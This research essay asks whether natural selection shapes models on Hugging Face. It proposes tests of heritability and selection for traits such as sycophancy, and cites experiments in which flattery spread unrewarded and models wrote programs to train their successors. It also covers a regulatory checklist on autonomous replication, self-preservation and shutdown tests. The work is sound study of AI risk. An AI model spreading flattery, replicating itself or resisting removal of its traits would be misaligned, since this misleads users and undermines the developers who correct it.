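Many facts about model hubs look Darwinian but can't show whether selection is occurring, because natural selection, dispersed breeding, and design and luck all predict them. One is the gap in popularity between a few models and the rest. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, found that 52 of 4,121 models accounted for 80 per cent of all fine-tuned models. Users might have picked those 52 for their qualities, but the fame of a few companies, or users repeatedly copying each other's choices, could produce much the same gap.

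Bhandari and colleagues do estimate what they call each model's "relative fitness". They borrowed a formula from research on scientific citations to describe how many fine-tuned models a base model has $t$ months after its release:

$$c(t) = e^{\lambda\,\Phi\left(\frac{\ln t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)} - 1$$

Here $\lambda$ is the relative fitness, $\mu$ sets how soon interest peaks and $\sigma$ sets how long it lasts. The function $\Phi$ rises from 0 to 1 over time, so the eventual total is $e^{\lambda} - 1$. A model with a $\lambda$ of 3 would end up with about 19 fine-tuned models, and one with a $\lambda$ of 5 with about 147. The curve fits most models reasonably well, but $\lambda$ is estimated from the counts, so it can't explain them. A test for selection needs a separate measurement of the model's traits.

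### What each reading predicts

The most useful observations are those that would differ depending on which reading is right. On a model hub, a person picks nearly every parent model, so "natural selection" in this table means that traits spread without anyone choosing those traits.

| Observation | Natural selection | Dispersed breeding | Design and luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among models with the same base, uploader and date, a behavioural trait predicts the number of derivatives | Yes | Yes, if users notice the trait or something that goes with it | No more than random copying would produce |
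| The same trait becomes more common in separate families, though nobody aims at it | Yes | Only as a side effect of something people want | Only if developers share data or tools |
| A trait spreads although users, judging blind, don't prefer it | Yes | Only alongside a trait they do prefer | Yes, if a famous uploader's models happen to have it |
| A trait recovers after developers try to remove it | Yes, because models that keep it leave more derivatives | Only if some people want it back | Only if the removal failed or later training restores it |
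| Change builds up over many generations | Yes | Yes | Possible, but through training, not unequal numbers of derivatives |
| A popular benchmark closes | Traits that it never scored keep spreading | Users start choosing by something else | Developers train for something else |

### Traits that predict derivatives

Suppose a developer uploads two fine-tuned versions of the same Qwen model in the same week. One corrects users' mistakes and the other agrees with them. If the agreeable version gets more derivatives, the base model, the developer's name and the date can't explain the difference. One pair proves little, because one version was likely to come out ahead anyway. But if the agreeable version usually had more derivatives across several hundred such pairs, luck would be a poor explanation.

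Even then, users might not care about agreeableness itself, because it could accompany something else they want. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) call this *hitchhiking* in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, and they produced it in a single model. They trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. In most runs, each question came with a suggested answer, and these suggestions were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the models learned to follow almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. At 10 or 25 per cent, they did not learn this habit, probably because each question had four options, so a suggestion that was right at most a quarter of the time was no better than a guess.

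Soubki and colleagues treated the model's possible answers as a population in which training makes some answers more common and others rarer, so the Price equation applies. Training doesn't change how sycophantic a given answer is, so the transmission term is zero and the selection term should account for the whole change in sycophancy. It did so to within 3.3 percentage points. The experiment shows that a selection term can be large for a trait that nobody rewards, although it involved no hub and no users choosing between models.

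Biologists can separate a trait's effects from those of the traits that occur with it by altering that trait alone. As Soubki and colleagues recount, Malte Andersson glued extra feathers to the tails of some male widowbirds in 1982 and trimmed the tails of others. The males with lengthened tails mated more successfully. Researchers could likewise make two copies of a model that differ as little as possible except in how readily they agree with users, then ask developers to try both and build on one. Uploading the copies to a hub would be more realistic, but an unknown uploader might wait years for enough derivative models, and some people who downloaded the agreeable copy would get bad advice.

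### Traits that nobody aimed at

Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in 1959. According to Soubki and colleagues, within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. An unwanted trait can therefore spread under strict breeding, so finding one in models on a hub wouldn't by itself be evidence of natural selection.

A rise in flattery among Qwen, Llama and Gemma derivatives alike would be more telling, because common descent couldn't explain the same change in three separate families. But if developers fine-tuned all three on one popular dataset full of compliments, each family would become more flattering without any selection. The rise would count as evidence of selection only if the more flattering parents within each family also had more derivatives. The shift towards English doesn't meet this standard, because Laufer and colleagues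 didn't test whether English-only parents have more derivatives.

Blind judging would help distinguish breeding from natural selection. Researchers could show developers the work of two models without names, download counts or rankings, and ask which model they would rather build on. In a second round, the researchers would explain the trait being studied and its effects before asking again.

If developers preferred the flattering model both before and after learning about the flattery, they would be breeding for a trait they like. If they preferred it only until they learned about the flattery, flattery would be a good candidate for a selfish trait, though their choices would still be spreading it, as in Darwin's unconscious selection. If they preferred it neither time, researchers would have to look for another reason the flattery spread, such as a useful trait that comes with it, a famous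 uploader or a ranking that favors flattering models. The case for natural selection would be strongest if they found no such reason.

Arena already collects votes on anonymous answers, but its voters judge one exchange at a time. A developer may work with a model for months and come to dislike something they liked at first.

### Traits that come back

Suppose developers retrain the models in a family to stop flattering users and succeed with nine out of ten. If flattering models leave twice as many derivatives as the others, and derivatives behave like their parents, the share of models that flatter will rise from 10 per cent to 18, 31, 47 and then 64 per cent over four generations. If flattery doesn't affect the number of derivatives, the share should stay near 10 per cent. The evidence for selection is the rise, because a trait may persist merely because the retraining didn't work.

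Researchers would therefore have to test the models soon after the retraining, using several different prompts. As Vo and colleagues found with owls, a model can carry a trait without showing it. A later developer could accidentally bring out a hidden trait, which would then look as if it had recovered.

A real recovery would still fit the breeding view if people wanted the trait back. For example, companies train models to refuse dangerous requests and some hobbyists remove the refusals, so human choice is enough to explain the return of permissive models. Recovery would point towards natural selection only if the trait became common again even though developers kept trying to remove it and users didn't ask for it.

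### Change over many generations

A large difference between a derivative and its base model need not come from selection, because a single developer can produce it in one step. Selection usually explains the build-up of many small changes, each of which became common before the next one arose. To look for this build-up, researchers could compare a fifth-generation model with the best model they can make directly from the base, using all the same training data at once. They would also need to examine the branches that nobody continued, because a developer who improved one model in five planned stages could get the same result without any selection.

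Few model families on Hugging Face are suitable, because most have many siblings but few generations. In some tests on Hugging Face models, Shang and colleagues used pairs of siblings in place of grandparents and grandchildren, because both are two rounds of fine-tuning apart. That is reasonable for measuring similarity, but siblings can't show change accumulating over generations.

Boudry thinks a desire for self-preservation or dominance would take thousands of generations of blind selection to arise, unless somebody programmed it. If he is right, even a lineage of nearly 40 generations is much too short, and we would learn little from failing to find such a desire in the models on a hub. A simpler trait, such as agreeing with users, could change much sooner.

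Experiments can produce longer lineages, though not yet of the ordinary kind. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) compares several ways language models might reproduce. In one method, a small model writes a program that trains its successor, and errors in the writing act as mutations. In one line of three generations, 43 of 60 offspring were exact copies and every mutant failed to reproduce. Hintze then added comments, which don't affect how the program runs. A harmless mutation in a comment passed to all 20 of the mutant's offspring.

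When Hintze applied selection, the selected parts of these programs adapted while the rest drifted. This suggests a control for hub studies. Selection becomes a more plausible explanation for a steady change in agreeableness across a model family if an irrelevant trait, such as a preference for owls over foxes, changes in no particular direction. Hintze also lists copying a model and fine-tuning the copy, the method closest to what people do on hubs, but didn't test it.

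### A feasible study

A single study could cover several of these tests:

1. Choose parent models from at least ten families, in groups with the same base, uploader and month. Include parents that have no derivatives.
2. Confirm each recorded parent from the weights where possible.
3. Give every parent and a random sample of its derivatives the same behavioural tests.
4. Estimate heritability from the slope of derivatives' scores against their parents' scores.
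5. Count each parent's derivatives, other than quantizations, during the year after its upload, and calculate the selection term within each group.
6. Compare the result with simulations of random copying.

With about 780 parent models, researchers would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1 between a trait and the number of derivatives, by the usual formula. They would probably need more parents than that because derivative counts are so lopsided. For the heritability estimate, they should also fine-tune some of the parents on the same data.

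Checking descent matters because parent tags are optional and nobody verifies them, as *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* points out. An uploader may forget to name the parent, name the wrong one, or republish somebody else's model.

To measure sycophancy, the researchers could use Soubki and colleagues' method of asking a model the same question with two different wrong suggestions and checking whether its answer changes to match. This separates a model that follows the user from one that is merely bad at arithmetic. Refusals, admissions of ignorance and a few irrelevant preferences would need separate tests.

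Testing would miss most rare faults. A fault that appears once in 10,000 answers has less than a 10 per cent chance of showing up in 1,000 test answers, so it is easy to see why Müller and colleagues don't trust behavioural testing to rule out rare catastrophes.

The selection term within a group is the covariance between parents' trait scores and their numbers of derivatives. If researchers test the version the developer first uploaded, popularity can't have caused the behaviour.

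The simulation would keep the real models, their dates and their trait scores, but choose parents by random copying. It would have to give new models a small chance of a first derivative and let interest in old ones fade, as in Bhandari and colleagues' curves. A thousand runs would show how large a selection term random copying alone can produce.

Even if nobody cared how models behave, developers on a hub might also choose popular models more often than random copying predicts, or avoid them to stand out. *Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture* (2021) estimates such effects from the changing popularity of baby names and dog breeds. *Quo nomine vis vocari?* (2026) tests popes' chosen names against random copying and against versions in which popes favour or avoid common names. The hub simulation should include the same alternatives.

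The data should also cover unpopular models. *Inferring processes of cultural transmission* (2017) shows that, under random copying, the number of variants with $k$ offspring falls in proportion to $k^{-3/2}$ up to a cut-off. There should therefore be an eighth as many variants with 40 offspring as with 10. In a complete record of Australian baby names, random copying was a plausible explanation for the common names, but the rare names did not fit the pattern. A study of only the most popular names would have missed that mismatch.

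Ability is probably the most serious confound, because capable models might also be more agreeable. Researchers would have to compare models with similar test scores or estimate the effects of ability and agreeableness together. Publicity is harder to control for, since a company may announce one model and upload another without announcing it. Hugging Face's historical records also have gaps. Bhandari and colleagues had to identify fine-tuned models from inconsistent labels and names. Because the site gives only total downloads, they began recording the totals daily in September 2024. Models that uploaders have deleted would be missing unless an earlier snapshot included them.

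The timing of measurements matters too. In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 features of a model's internal activity while they trained it on word problems. Features associated with correct answers at the start generally grew, but levelled off within the first three to five of 20 training steps, while accuracy kept improving. Measuring only the later steps would have shown little selection. A hub study that began after a trait had become nearly universal would have the same problem.

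Design and luck would be hard to defend as explanations if derivatives inherited a behavioural trait and its selection term was larger than the simulations produced, both in several families and among models from the same uploader. Dispersed breeding would lose support if developers didn't prefer the traits that spread in blind tests, and those traits didn't occur alongside any that developers did prefer. The natural-selection reading would lose support if developers knew about and chose every trait that spread. If no trait predicted the number of derivatives, both kinds of selection would look less likely, but only for the traits in the study and for effects large enough to detect.

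### When the selector changes

Researchers can also look for times when Hugging Face's users suddenly had a different reason to choose a model. Suppose a popular leaderboard bases half of each model's score on maths, then stops counting maths. If models that were good at maths had more derivatives before the change but not after it, users were probably choosing by the leaderboard. If models that were good at maths and models that were bad at it had equal numbers of derivatives throughout, but derivatives stopped improving on their parent models at maths after the change, developers had been training for the leaderboard and users hadn't been selecting by it.

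Traits that the leaderboard never scored could also provide evidence. If flattery, for example, spread equally fast before and after the change, the leaderboard wasn't responsible. Natural selection could explain the spread, but so could people's steady liking for flattery.

Models that the leaderboard never covered, such as speech recognisers, could serve as a comparison group, because a general change in the hub's traffic would affect them too. The timing of the change is a bigger problem. Organisers may retire a benchmark because all the best models score highly, when users have little variation left to select from, or they may announce the closure months ahead. A scoring error that is later corrected would make a better experiment, because it changes models' rankings for reasons unrelated to their quality. Comparing models just above and just below the cut-off for a leaderboard's first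 page would also be a better test.

Dog breeding went through a much larger change of this kind. *Prevailing Clusters of Canine Behavioural Traits in Historical US Demand* traces the proliferation of more than 400 breeds to the mid-nineteenth century, when kennel clubs appeared and breeders began to put fashion before function. The new standards probably had a large effect, but so much else changed in that period that it is hard to say how large. A leaderboard that changes its formula on a known day would be easier to study.

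### Which tests have researchers run?

Researchers have tested parts of this programme separately. Laufer and colleagues ran the widest test of inheritance on a hub, comparing metadata and model cards, and made their dataset public. Wu and colleagues looked for features that predict downloads and likes, while Bhandari and colleagues fitted growth curves to counts of fine-tuned models. None of these studies tested how the models behave, so they can't be used to estimate the heritability or the selection term of a trait such as sycophancy. *Safety Direction Adapter* measured the safety of derivatives, but with only a few base models and a deliberately varied sample.

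Laboratory experiments have examined selection itself more closely than the hub studies have. Pilgrim and colleagues compared two payment rules in their simulated market, which in effect changed the selector under controlled conditions. Soubki and colleagues estimated selection terms for behaviour directly. Neither experiment involved hub users choosing between models. None of the hub studies tested developers' preferences blind, measured a trait before and after people tried to remove it, or compared users' choices before and after a leaderboard changed.

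### Rana and Singh's five properties

Rana and Singh approach the evidence from the side of regulation. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment", which would establish whether an AI system and the software around it contain a working evolutionary loop. At a minimum it would cover five properties. An ordinary merged model, made by averaging the weights of two Qwen derivatives and uploading the result, has some of them:

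| Property | In an ordinary merged model |
|---|---|
| Autonomous replication, or creation of new instances | Missing. A person has to copy or run the file. |
| Heritable persistence of prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies | Partly present. Later derivatives start from its weights, but it has no memory or tools of its own to pass on. |
| Mechanisms for variation, such as rewriting, fine-tuning, merging or self-modification | Present, but people supply them. |
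| Selection pressures from rewards, benchmarks, engagement, markets, survival or evasion | Probably present, through rankings and users' choices. Nobody knows how strong they are. |
| Access to an environment through browsers, command lines, cloud services, robots or institutions | Missing. |

The merged model has, at least partly, three of the five properties, and these are close to Lewontin's conditions of heredity, variation and differential fitness. The two it lacks concern what a system can do without help. A merged model could therefore belong to an evolving population without being the kind of system that worries Rana and Singh most. Their example of an urgent case is Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during a continuous run.

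The assessment also doesn't show whether selection has happened, because a system could have all five properties when it is released, before it has any descendants. Rana and Singh want regulators to set explicit limits, including shutdown tests that developers specify in advance and a ban on systems that acquire cloud computing by themselves. They don't say how faithfully a trait must pass to the next generation, or how strongly it must affect reproduction, before a system counts as evolvable. The slope and the selection term from a hub study could supply those figures.

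The result for a merged model would also change if somebody ran it inside an agent with a command line and a cloud account, so assessing only the model file on the hub isn't enough.
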